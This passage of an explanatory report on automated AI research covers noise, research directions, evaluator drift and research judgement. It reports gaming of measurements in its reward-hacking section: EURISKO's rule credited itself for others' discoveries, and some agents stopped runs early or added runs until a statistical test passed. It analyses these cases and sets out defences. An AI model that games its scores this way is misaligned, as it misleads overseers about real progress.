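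Noise also becomes a bigger problem as a research direction matures, because gains get smaller and take more runs to confirm. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs. To confirm a gain of 0.01 with reasonable confidence (a gain twice its standard error), the system needs about 8 runs each of the old and new versions. A gain of 0.005 needs 32 runs of each, and a gain of 0.0025 needs 128. Each time the gain halves, the number of runs needed quadruples. In the model of feedback, this lowers r, the returns to research, so a noisy score can slow down a system even if new ideas are no harder to find.

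### Three directions compared

Faster model training, machine-checked mathematics and drug discovery score well on different criteria. The last row of the table comes from the definition of self-acceleration, which requires results to change the system doing the research.

| | Faster model training | Machine-checked mathematics | Drug discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the score track the goal? | Partly, since gains on small models may not carry over to large ones | Yes for correctness, no for importance | Poorly in the laboratory, much better in patients |
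| How long is a trial? | Minutes to hours | Often hours | Days to weeks in the laboratory, years in patients |
| How noisy is the score? | Enough to hide small gains | Hardly at all | Very |
| How much room is left? | A lot overall, little in any one contest | A great deal | A great deal |
| Do results speed up the research? | Yes, if they carry over to the system's own training | Only if later work uses them | Rarely |

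Faster training is the natural first choice for a self-accelerating system because it is the only one of the three directions that directly speeds up the next experiments. Prime Intellect ran agents 153 times, for up to eight days each, on machines with eight high-end chips and no internet access. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry needed 2,600. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps, which closed 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 came second among the models and closed 54%. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled published ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how well agents can search a known area than of how much room for improvement remains beyond it.

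In mathematics, a person or a model can write a proof in a language such as Lean, and a computer can then check that every step follows from the ones before. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so about 9% of them led to a published result.

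According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. Complete machine-checked proofs accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at between $100 and $1,000. The model made about 17 attempts for every full solution, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost between about $1,700 and $17,000.

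That calculation is possible only because OpenAI published the number of problems it tried. When the company released ten mathematical results in August, each costing less than $2,000, Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't said how many other problems had cost as much without being solved. Anyone who wants to show that a system's research is getting cheaper has to count the failures, because otherwise a change in the choice of problems will look like a change in the system.

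A proof checker can't determine whether a theorem matters, so a system that earned a point for every valid proof could score well by proving trivial facts, such as the sums of 900-digit numbers. People therefore have to supply the list of problems, and most of those problems offer no partial credit to guide the search. A new theorem doesn't automatically make the model better at proving the next one, but it can help if later proofs build on it. This happened in OpenAI's release, where four other papers cite a major result about the Riemann zeta function, and the proof about Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers depends on two other new papers.

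Building on earlier results also spreads mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch, the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a machine-checked proof. A system that uses its own results within hours leaves far less time to catch such errors than the years human researchers have before much depends on a result.

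In drug discovery, the fast tests are less trustworthy than the slow ones. An assay, a laboratory test of how a molecule acts on cells or proteins, can take days or weeks. Most drugs that look promising in the laboratory later fail in patient trials, which take years. In Wei's simpler medical example, anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether that diet is good for people in general would take years.

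Suppose designing a batch of molecules takes one week, and making and testing them takes four. The laboratory can complete about 10 rounds a year. A system that designed the molecules instantly would raise this to 13. By comparison, one machine could complete about 105,000 five-minute training runs in a year, one after the other. A laboratory can learn more from each round by testing thousands of molecules in parallel, but it still has to run the rounds one after another. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes systems that connect AI to robots so that the AI can run laboratory experiments itself. Robots can save the time people spend handling samples, but they don't make cells grow faster.

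When AI speeds up the early stages of research, the bottleneck moves to testing. With a human designer, making and testing the molecules takes four of the five weeks in each round. Once design is instant, making and testing takes up the whole round, and new ideas arrive faster than the laboratory can test them.

A laboratory's backlog of untested hypotheses can grow while its rate of discovery stays the same. If a laboratory can test 10 hypotheses a month and one in 20 is right, it makes one discovery every two months. If AI increases the number of new hypotheses from 10 to 30 a month, the backlog grows by 20 a month and the rate of discovery doesn't change. If AI can also rank the hypotheses well enough to double the share of tested ones that are right, the laboratory makes one discovery a month without running more tests. When tests are slow, better judgement about which hypotheses to test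 helps more than generating them faster. Hamid names drug discovery, chemistry, biology and robotics as fields where Mirendil could put AI research in the hands of the people closest to a problem. In drug discovery, chemistry and biology, the pace of laboratory work would still limit a system that got steadily faster at AI research.

### Reward hacking and drifting evaluators

Reward hacking means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. An early case comes from EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed in the early 1980s to discover new concepts and rules of thumb. EURISKO gave each of its rules a numerical rating, which rose when the rule contributed to a valuable discovery, and it relied more on highly rated rules. One rule that EURISKO had written soon reached almost the maximum rating. Lenat found that whenever another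 rule made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Worth was a reasonable measure of usefulness until a rule could edit the list that worth depended on. Such rules were hard to guard against because they could access EURISKO's own code, including any safeguards in it. Lenat eventually moved a small part of the program to where the rules couldn't modify it. A false score does more damage in a self-improving system than in an ordinary test because it also affects later research. EURISKO used worth to decide which rules would do the next round of research, so a rule that edited the list would have received more and more of the program's time while discovering nothing.

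Present-day agents have found subtler ways to cheat. In Prime Intellect's earlier experiments, some stopped runs much too early, and some exploited the number of samples to pass a statistical test. An agent can do this, for instance, by adding runs until the average happens to dip below the threshold and then stopping. Prime Intellect responded by requiring exactly eight runs. It also put the verifying program beyond the agents' control, much as Lenat had done. A separate language model then audited the runs every hour and found no cheating in hundreds of reports.

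Beren (2026) argues in *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* that reward hacking has become substantially worse and more sophisticated as companies have scaled up training on automatically checked tasks. Anthropic also reports that its research agents hacked their scores in ways its staff had not anticipated. These accounts are compatible with Prime Intellect's clean record, because its contest has advantages that a new research direction lacks: a single score, one file to edit and years of human experience with the loopholes.

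A score can also rise without progress toward the goal, even when the system isn't cheating. A-Evo Lab built a system that spent several weeks improving a 30-billion-parameter model without human help. In the model's weakest area of reasoning, new candidates raised the system's internal score to record highs but did no better on an outside test. The system could detect this only because it had the outside score for comparison, and it then changed its search. The finished model scored 0.86 on the outside test, against 0.87 for the best human entry.

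Fixed tests eventually become too easy. An evaluator that improves along with the system could keep the test difficult for much longer than people could by hand. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which agents and their evaluators evolve together, each helping to improve the other. The researchers call the work preliminary. One risk is that the evaluator may drift. If its scores for the same work rise by 2% each round, they will be 22% higher after ten rounds even if the agent hasn't changed. The agent and evaluator may also come to share a blind spot, with no pressure on either to correct it.

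Drift is easy to detect if people keep old versions of the agent and the evaluator. They can score the new agent with the original evaluator and the original agent with the new evaluator. If the new agent scores higher than the original under both evaluators, more lenient scoring can't explain the difference. This check roughly doubles the amount of scoring, and it won't catch flaws that both evaluators miss.

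### Selection by luck

A system can report steady progress without making any, even if its evaluator is unbiased and the system doesn't cheat. Suppose it produces 100 equally good candidates, and the evaluator scores each with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.01. The system will pick the candidate with the highest score, which is the one with the most favorable error. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will look about 0.025 better than it is.

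The illusion grows with the number of candidates:

| Equally good candidates | How much better the winner looks than it is |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.039 |

This can make a system appear to self-accelerate when it isn't improving. If the system becomes able to try ten times as many candidates a day, its apparent daily gains will grow even if every candidate is worthless. Luck can also hold back real progress. If the system records the lucky winner's score and requires new candidates to beat it, a candidate that really is better by 0.01 has only about a 7% chance of passing in a single run.

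The randomness in real training experiments comes largely from the seed, a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the model's starting point. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites a study that ran unchanged code 693 times on a benchmark similar to the NanoGPT contest. The study estimated that a check with a single seed would accept about one useless change in seven as an improvement. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a team that treated every difference between two training recipes as real until it reran one recipe with different seeds. The results of these otherwise identical runs varied about twice as much as the sampling error that researchers usually report. *SERA* (2026), a paper on coding agents, recommends scepticism about gains below 2–3% measured with only three seeds.

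Careful teams can still accept doubtful gains. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a group of nine agents that improved the training of a small language model. They kept seven improvements from about 75 experiments and lowered the error on held-out text from 0.9948 to 0.9777. Scores varied by about 0.001 between runs, so the total gain of 0.017 is far too large to be luck. But one of the accepted changes lowered the error by only 0.0004, and the agents confirmed it with just a second seed. With that much noise, confirming such a small gain would take dozens of runs, so this change may not have contributed to the total.

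### What the defences cost

A held-out test can detect when a system has learned the quirks of its usual test, because the system can't see the held-out test's contents or scores while it works. But it uses up data the system could have learned from, and it becomes less reliable as its scores are used to make choices. If the system gets a held-out score for each of its 100 candidates and picks the best, luck tends to inflate that score as much as it would on any other test with the same noise. People therefore have to either reveal the scores rarely, which leaves the system without feedback for longer, or keep writing new tests.

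Repeated runs reduce the effect of luck, but the choice of which candidates to rerun matters a great deal. Running all 100 candidates from the earlier example eight times would take 800 runs and still overestimate the winner's score by 0.009. It is more efficient to run every candidate once, take the top five, discard their scores and give each of them eight fresh runs. This takes only 140 runs and reduces the overestimate to about 0.004, but it permanently eliminates any good candidate that misses the top five because of an unlucky first run.

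Prime Intellect used a strict version of the final check. The goal was 3.28, but a record had to average below 3.2786 over eight runs, which cut the chance of passing by luck to about one in a thousand per attempt. An agent that submitted 100 different methods, each performing exactly at 3.28, would still have about a 10% chance of at least one false record. Prime Intellect deliberately left some of the noise out of the instructions and slightly overstated the rest. In 62 of about 100 agent runs, the agents measured the noise themselves, and those runs were concentrated at the top of the results.

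Proof checkers come closest to removing both luck and cheating, but they only establish that a proof is valid for the statement in the code. Someone still has to confirm that this is the statement people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, shows that a natural way of writing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is false. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a solution. Lean accepts the false statement without an error, though it would reject any attempted proof of it.

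The comparison is harder for advanced mathematics. A recent machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said it would. One paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

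Running the check can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came to 13 million lines of Lean, and Xena's author could compile it only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Checking proofs this way is still much less work than having experts read every step. It also divides the work well, because the computer checks the long part and people only have to check the short part.

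Human reviewers are the only defence that can judge whether a result matters or whether the score was the right one, but they are slow and fallible. In February 2026 OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems from the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says correctness is hard to establish in such work without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, experts overturned one proof that the company had been confident about and judged at least five others likely to be correct. Several more were still under review. Eight months later OpenAI released more than 700 papers in a day, a much larger volume to review than the ten attempts that had kept specialists busy.

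Some mathematicians want to understand a proof even when a reliable checker has accepted it. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), on the mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman says he believes results checked in Lean but considers this basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. A self-accelerating system can use a theorem that no person understands. The people who choose its direction may find it harder to work with such a theorem, because they have to decide what is worth proving next.

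### Workflow closure and scientific closure

Several systems can now propose an idea, run the experiment, write the paper and review it without human help. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems*, argue that completing these steps doesn't establish a scientific result. Workflow closure means a system completes the whole cycle using its own evaluators. Scientific closure requires results to hold up when judged against several goals that can't be reduced to one number, pass checks by evaluators independent of the system, and reach researchers who can challenge and reuse them.

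Wang and colleagues checked whether 21 research systems met these requirements. Seventeen used a single number to decide what to keep. Fifteen relied on their own reviews, closely related models or benchmark scores for validation, and 19 ended with a score or a paper and gave the research community no regular way to respond. None of the 21 fully met any of the requirements. Even The AI Scientist, whose papers passed the first round of peer review at a conference workshop, only partly met the requirement for independent checks, because the reviews came after the work and didn't guide it.

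Wang and colleagues expect the weaknesses to reinforce each other. A system with a single score can easily check itself, which leaves little reason to consult outsiders, and without outsiders nobody questions the score. Two models from the same family may agree because they make the same mistakes, so adding a second reviewer from that family gives less protection than it seems to.

The audit is limited because Wang and colleagues applied their own ratings and because several of the 21 systems closely copy Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, so the totals partly count the same choice several times. The argument is also stronger for some results than for others. If a script trains the same model to the same loss in half the time, anyone can confirm this by running it, and the system benefits even if no other researchers are interested. But the system's own score is poor evidence for an explanation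 of why the script is faster, or for a claim that the method will work on much larger models. If the system plans its next year of research around such an explanation, it matters whether the explanation is true.

Wang and colleagues found four systems, all outside the main group, that had built external checks into the loop. Robin, which searches for new treatments, doesn't treat a molecule as validated until a laboratory assay confirms it, and the antibody designer Latent-Y also depends on laboratory experiments. CRISPR-GPT, an assistant for gene editing, needs an expert's approval at critical points, and a project in mathematical physics combined Lean with supervision by a mathematician. In each case, a result can't count as progress until the external check is complete, so the check limits how fast the research can move.

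## Abilities needed to run the research loop

A system with a suitable direction and a trustworthy score still has to do the research. One cycle has eight steps, each of which requires a different ability:

| Step | Ability | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Read earlier work | Finding what is relevant without being confined to it | The system repeats known failures or only copies published methods |
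| Propose an idea | Thinking of a change that is new and worth testing | It keeps suggesting the obvious next step |
| Write the code | Turning the idea into a program that really tests it | Programs crash or test something else |
| Run the experiment | Managing machines, data and time limits | Runs stall or end too early |
| Find faults | Telling a bug from a bad idea | It drops good ideas because of its own mistakes |
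| Interpret the result | Telling a real effect from noise and finding its cause | It accepts lucky gains and explains them wrongly |
| Record the lesson | Noting what happened and under which conditions | It repeats experiments or rules ideas out for good after one failure |
| Decide what to try next | Research judgement | It stays on dead ends |

The more steps a research cycle has, the more likely it is to contain a mistake. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, about a third of its eight-step cycles will contain at least one mistake. At 80% a step, about five in six will. A crash does fairly little harm, because the system can detect it. A program that runs but tests the wrong thing does more harm, because the system records a false conclusion and plans later experiments around it.

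### One cycle from start to finish

In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) built a system whose parts correspond closely to these steps. One of its tasks was to improve attention, the part of a language model that determines how each word draws on the words before it. With standard attention, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. The system looked for designs that needed less computation, starting from a human design called DeltaNet.

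Before the search began, the team collected about 150 notes from 100 papers. In each round, the system picks one of its ten best designs so far, looks at others from its top 50 and retrieves related notes. A language model then writes a new design as a complete program and explains why it should work. One check discards ideas that are too similar to earlier ones. Another looks for errors before training starts, such as letting the model being trained see the words it has to predict, which would give it an excellent but meaningless score.

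The system then trains a small model with the new design, and a debugging agent tries to repair any program that crashes. A component called the analyser reads the full logs and writes a short report. The system stores the report with the program and its score, so later rounds can use all three.

Xu and colleagues tested what the notes and the analyser contributed by removing each in turn and running the system on the circle-packing problem. Without the notes, the system started slowly but later jumped to higher scores and kept improving. Without the analyser, it started well but then went a long time with little improvement. So reading earlier work mainly gave the system a head start, while interpreting results kept it improving. The evidence is limited to three runs of each version on a fairly easy problem.

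### Strong engineering, uneven diagnosis

The best systems of 2026 are good at writing code and running experiments. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models read recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments. Other agents had at most 45 minutes on one chip for each experiment, and got 412 of them to run and produce a result. On larger jobs the success rate is lower but rising fast. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another Claude model.

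Finding faults is harder, because a bug and a bad idea can produce the same score. In Prime Intellect's runs on the NanoGPT contest, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, tried a training method called SOAP and got a loss of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for the usual method. It reproduced the failure on a tiny artificial problem and found that SOAP's changes to the model were almost at right angles to the direction that would reduce the error. After a repair, the loss fell to 3.57, which was still worse than the usual method, so Kimi K3 dropped SOAP.

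Weaker models often treated crashes in their own code as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful technique, row normalisation, because of bugs in its code. Without the logs, an observer would conclude that Grok had tested the technique and found it useless.

A correct program can still produce an uninformative result. In Kanke's experiments, tests proposed by the small model GPT-6 Luna were sound as often as those proposed by the larger GPT-6.1 Sol. But reviewers thought only 38% of Luna's sound tests produced evidence about the hypothesis, compared with 74% of Sol's.

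A system can also misread an informative result if it relies on a fixed pass mark. Four sets of proposals included nearly the same test of whether a model's own errors do more harm than random errors of equal size. The reviewers thought all four results supported the idea. Three proposals required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed. A system that recorded only passes and failures would have drawn opposite conclusions from the same finding.

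Reading existing work can hinder agents as well as help them. Prime Intellect suspected that agents in its earlier experiments struggled to find new ideas because they concentrated on existing contest entries. It removed their internet access for the later runs, and in a few comparisons this seemed to make the models slightly more creative.

### Three sets of runs

ASI-Evolve, Prime Intellect's agents and a system built by the startup Recursive all improved parts of AI development:

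| Runs | Measure | Baseline | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-Evolve | Attention design: average accuracy (%) | 51.04 | 52.01 |
| ASI-Evolve | Training data: average over 18 tests (%) | 40.17 | 44.13 |
| ASI-Evolve | Learning algorithm: score on OlympiadBench, a mathematics test (%) | 45.92 | 50.96 |
| Prime Intellect | NanoGPT: training steps (fewer is better) | 3,290 | 2,726 |
| Recursive | NanoChat: prediction error after five minutes of training (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
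| Recursive | NanoGPT: training time (lower is better) | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| Recursive | GPU code: average score, where 1 is the estimated optimum | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The baselines differ in how hard they are to beat. Recursive's were the best public results at the time. Prime Intellect's agents started well behind the human record of 2,600 steps and never reached it. ASI-Evolve's were respected human methods or, for the training data, the original data before cleaning.

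ASI-Evolve reduced the computing it needed by testing most attention designs on very small models. Xu and colleagues say that validating one candidate in this kind of work takes tens to hundreds of chip-hours. Over 1,773 rounds, 105 designs beat DeltaNet in models of 340 million parameters. The team then tested five of these in models of 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens (pieces of text). The best design improved accuracy by 0.97 percentage points over DeltaNet, nearly three times the gain of Mamba2, a leading human design. The other four gained between 0.07 and 0.75 points. But better accuracy doesn't guarantee faster research. The system doesn't write the low-level code that makes a design run fast, so a well-optimised human design may still run faster.

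ASI-Evolve wrote rules for cleaning 672 billion tokens of training data, mostly academic text. Models trained on the cleaned text gained 3.96 points on average, but four multiple-choice tests account for 88% of the total gain. The model trained on the original text had scored close to chance on those four, so the cleaning seems to have given the model a basic ability to answer such questions. Scores on seven of the other tests stayed the same or fell slightly.

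The search for a learning algorithm started from GRPO, a widely used method for training models by trial and error. Over 300 rounds, the search produced ten algorithms that beat GRPO on a small model, and three of those gave statistically significant gains on a larger one. The largest reported gain was 12.5 points on a short mathematics test. The 5-point gain on OlympiadBench is more reliable because that test has many more questions.

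Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models, compared them after about 24 hours and continued the most promising one. The longest listed run, by Claude Fable 5, lasted 8.7 days, or about 1,700 chip-hours on its eight chips. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an earlier test in which two older agents used about 14,000 chip-hours on roughly 10,000 training runs. They got down to 2,930 steps when the human baseline was 2,990.

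Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that runs many lines of research at once, combines the promising ones and checks gains for luck and reward hacking. On NanoChat, Recursive's version reached a given quality about 1.3 times as fast as the previous best entry, which a group of people and their agents had produced. For this comparison, the company removed minor reward hacks from the earlier entry and then tested it with ten seeds. The system's NanoGPT record was only 2.8% faster than the previous one. On GPU code, the system closed 18% of the gap to the estimated optimum across 235 routines.

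Richard Socher, one of the company's founders, said in a talk, also called *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (Socher, 2026), that the NanoChat search took a little more than a day or two and the GPU code a couple of days. We can't infer the computing budget from those times, because the number of parallel experiments could be small or very large. Socher also distinguished this work from recursive self-improvement (RSI). He said improving some other small model is "an important milestone, but it's not actual RSI", which he thinks requires the system to update all of itself.

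### New ideas, recombination and tuning

An improvement can come from tuning the settings of a known method, from combining known methods, or from a new idea. Tuning stops producing improvements first, because a method has a limited number of settings. Combining methods can produce improvements for much longer, especially if the system can combine its own discoveries too.

Of the three, only ASI-Evolve's attention search has a count of where its designs came from. Of all its designs, 51.7% drew mainly on published work, 38.2% drew mainly on the system's earlier experiments, and 10.1% were new. Among the 105 successful designs, the share based on earlier experiments rose to 44.8% and the share of new ones fell to 6.6%. These shares imply success rates of about 7% for designs based on earlier experiments, 5.5% for those based on published work, and 4% for new ones. Only about seven new designs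 succeeded, so their lower rate could be chance. A lower rate would also be unsurprising, since a new idea is riskier than a variation on one that has already worked.

The five best designs all adjust how much computation goes to nearby and distant words according to the text, whereas earlier designs fixed the split in advance. The combination of mechanisms may be new, but the individual mechanisms, such as gates that the model learns to open and close, are common in AI research.

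Prime Intellect's agents mostly tuned existing methods. Their successful changes included limiting how much each training step could change the model, keeping the learning rate high for longer, and averaging the model's weights near the end of training. Almost every model found the same winning ideas. Prime Intellect couldn't tell whether the lack of new methods was because the models weren't capable of inventing them or because the contest was too narrow.

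Socher made a stronger claim for Recursive's system, saying it had found "truly interesting novel ideas" as well as better settings. His example was a set of tables that store information about pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens and feed it into the attention layers through learned gates. Language processing has long used tables of short word sequences, and the starting code already had a simpler table for single tokens. The new tables are better described as an inventive extension than as a new principle, but they go well beyond tuning.

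Recursive also started its system from a deliberately plain model, with an error of 1.059. The system reduced this to 0.9344, slightly better than the previous public record. The company cautions that this doesn't prove the system discovered the techniques independently, since the underlying models may already have learned many of them. The search from the better starting code reached a lower error, 0.9109, so the human choices in that code may still have helped, although the two searches may not have had equal budgets.

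### Whether the gains came faster or slower

Prime Intellect published each model's result after 24 hours and at the end of its run, which makes it possible to compare the pace:

| Model | Steps saved on the first day | Steps saved per day afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 280 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 245 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 23 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 65 | 117 |

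Among the models that ran for more than a day, only Qwen3.8 Max got faster. This may be luck, because its run ended after less than two days and two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours. Choosing the best run after the first day also makes first-day gains look somewhat larger than they were, but that can't explain Fable's fall from 280 steps a day to 37.

The contest includes a little feedback, because a method that needs fewer steps shortens later experiments. By the end, Fable's method needed 17% fewer steps than the original. If each step took the same time, the same machine could run about 21% more experiments a day, far too small an increase to offset an 87% drop in daily progress.

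*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that implemented ideas from leading models and used the results to guide the next ideas. Within ten rounds, it cut the training time for a small model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. It also raised the score on a post-training task from 48.0% to 69.4%. But the models tended to stop finding improvements early.

The evidence from ASI-Evolve is less direct. Of the strong attention designs it found in the second half of its search, 78% were refinements of designs from before round 900. This fits a search with shrinking gains, but the scoring rule was partly responsible, because it was designed to reduce the differences between high scores in later rounds. ASI-Evolve's main results don't include a rate of gain per chip-hour, and Recursive's before-and-after scores don't show a rate either.

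These runs therefore show strong research ability within a fixed system, with mostly diminishing returns. None of their results changed the model doing the research.

### Research judgement

Research judgement, which many researchers call "research taste", includes choosing a problem, choosing an experiment and deciding when to stop. AI systems may be good at one of these and bad at another.

Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with its own researchers' choices. It took sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers had used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and selected 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that sent the work off course. Several Claude models saw only the work up to each moment and suggested what to do next. Another Claude model, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether the suggestion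 was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

The selection favours Claude because it includes only cases where the researcher's choice could have been better. Suppose a researcher and a model each choose well 70% of the time, independently of each other. If someone picks only moments when the researcher chose badly, the model will make the better choice in 70% of them, even though its judgement is no better than the researcher's.

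Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like. As a check, it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's choice was strong, and the models won only about 20% of those. If win rates of 64% and 20% were typical for weak and strong human choices, Claude would win most comparisons only if more than two-thirds of researchers' choices were weak.

The rise from 51% to 64%, about 17 more wins out of 129, is more informative because both models faced the same moments. However, the judge could see where the researcher's choice had led but had to guess where Claude's would have led, because nobody carried out Claude's suggestions.

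Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, solved this problem by running the chosen experiments. They created eight unpublished AI research tasks. To separate judgement from coding, they had the model under test design the experiments and interpret the results, while a fixed coding agent did the rest. They recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent, had the same 40 hours on one chip and weren't allowed AI help with their decisions. They used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

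Claude Opus 5.5 exceeded that standard. It was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time, so it would typically need about 17 hours to reach the score an expert reached in 40. It also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert. The plausible range for the efficiency figure is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight tasks. The tasks also gave quick, clear feedback, which favours the kind of research AI already does well.

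According to Jaffe and Sherburn, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends can be true because scores rise slowly late in a task. Suppose an expert reaches 98% of their final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model whose score is always about 2% higher than the expert's will match the expert's final score after 20 hours, which makes it twice as efficient as the expert, even though its final score is barely better.

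The choice between these measures can change forecasts a lot. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their efficiency trend into an existing forecasting model, which they call a naive calculation, the estimated chance that better research taste alone would lead to runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%.

TasteVal gives the model a problem and a score, whereas Kanke tested whether models can choose what to investigate. This is closer to Neyshabur's claim that a model given five directions can now pick the most promising one. Each agent read a new paper, proposed five experiments, predicted their outcomes and ranked them. Separate agents then attempted every experiment, regardless of rank, and three models judged the experiments' value.

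The judges considered 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. The agents' first choices matched the judges' favourites more often than random picks would have, but there was no evidence that they did better than taking whichever experiment the agent had written down first. Kanke also found no measurable improvement in the agents' predictions from their own reading and searching, compared with a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the proposals.

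Ranking proposals well matters more for ambitious research. Of the 415 proposals, 47% were worthwhile, so perfect ranking could at most slightly more than double the share of useful experiments. Only 73 (18%) were also non-obvious and went beyond the original paper, so perfect ranking could cut the number of experiments needed for each such success more than fivefold. The proposals were often predictable. On one paper, all eight sets from the four larger models began with the same check of a mathematical argument.

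Kanke's test has limits too. Models judged the value of the experiments, and two of the three judges were themselves being tested. The agents also knew that every experiment would run, so a bad ranking had no consequences for them.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the work that human research communities went on to do, and found that the proposals fell well short of matching it. The AI systems were better at finding the directions that people pursued than at turning those directions into the specific approaches that people tried. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap. But resemblance to human work is an imperfect measure of judgement, because a system would get no credit for a better approach that nobody else had thought of.

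Training may improve a system's judgement about which research ideas will succeed. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) turned published results into 11,488 pairs of ideas and trained small models to predict which idea in each pair would score higher. A system could produce similar training data from its own experiments, but it would have to test some ideas it expected to fail. Otherwise, it would never find out which good ideas it had rejected.

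### What long runs require

A system that runs for days must manage its resources and keep following its instructions, as well as complete each cycle. In the experiment with unpublished NeurIPS questions, agents given six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing kept poor track of their resources, drifted from their instructions, and stuck with failed approaches.

The system needs memory because the logs soon outgrow what a model can take in at once. Its notes should include the conditions of each test, since a change that failed once with one version of the training method may help with another. In Prime Intellect's runs, the stronger models retried failed ideas after the rest of the method changed. Claude Opus 5 returned to one setting under a new method and set a new record with it. Kimi K3 removed two mechanisms that had produced its previous record, because a later change had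 made them useless.

When Claude Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that did harm separately but helped together. Fifty rejected changes make 1,225 possible pairs. Training runs in Prime Intellect's earlier experiment took 1.4 chip-hours on average. At that rate, testing every pair would use about as much computing as Fable's entire 8.7-day run, so a system needs good records to know which few pairs to try.

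Error recovery becomes more important as runs get longer. If a system has a 1% chance each hour of making an error it can't recover from, it has a 79% chance of lasting a day but only a 12% chance of lasting 8.7 days. Kimi K3 wrote a tool that restored a clean copy of the training code after each experiment. Another agent noticed that its code had changed unexpectedly and suspected that one of its helpers had edited the shared files. It later told its helpers to analyse results without editing files or starting runs.

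A system that budgets its compute well can test more ideas properly. The stronger models in Prime Intellect's runs tested most ideas once, repeated borderline results with three seeds, and did the full eight repeats only when a record seemed likely. In forty-two of the runs, the models also discovered that repeating the same method with the same seed changed the result only slightly. By comparing two methods on a shared seed, they could detect smaller differences with the same amount of compute.

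Sometimes the best way to save money is to test an idea without training a model, and several agents built small simulations to do this. Kimi K3 used one to perfect a mathematical step in the training method, but the new version did slightly worse than the standard one in real training. The simulation was a cheap way to find a candidate, but only a training run could show whether it worked.

Companies have so far been cautious about letting agents make the larger spending decisions. Kanke cites a METR risk assessment of agents inside four leading AI companies. METR found no sign that any of the four relied on agents to choose what to research or how to spend the budget.

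## How a system keeps its gains

A research result improves a system only if the next round of work starts from it. Claude Fable 5 found a much better training method for NanoGPT, but Claude was the same model afterwards. If someone had restarted it without its files, it would have begun again from the original method.

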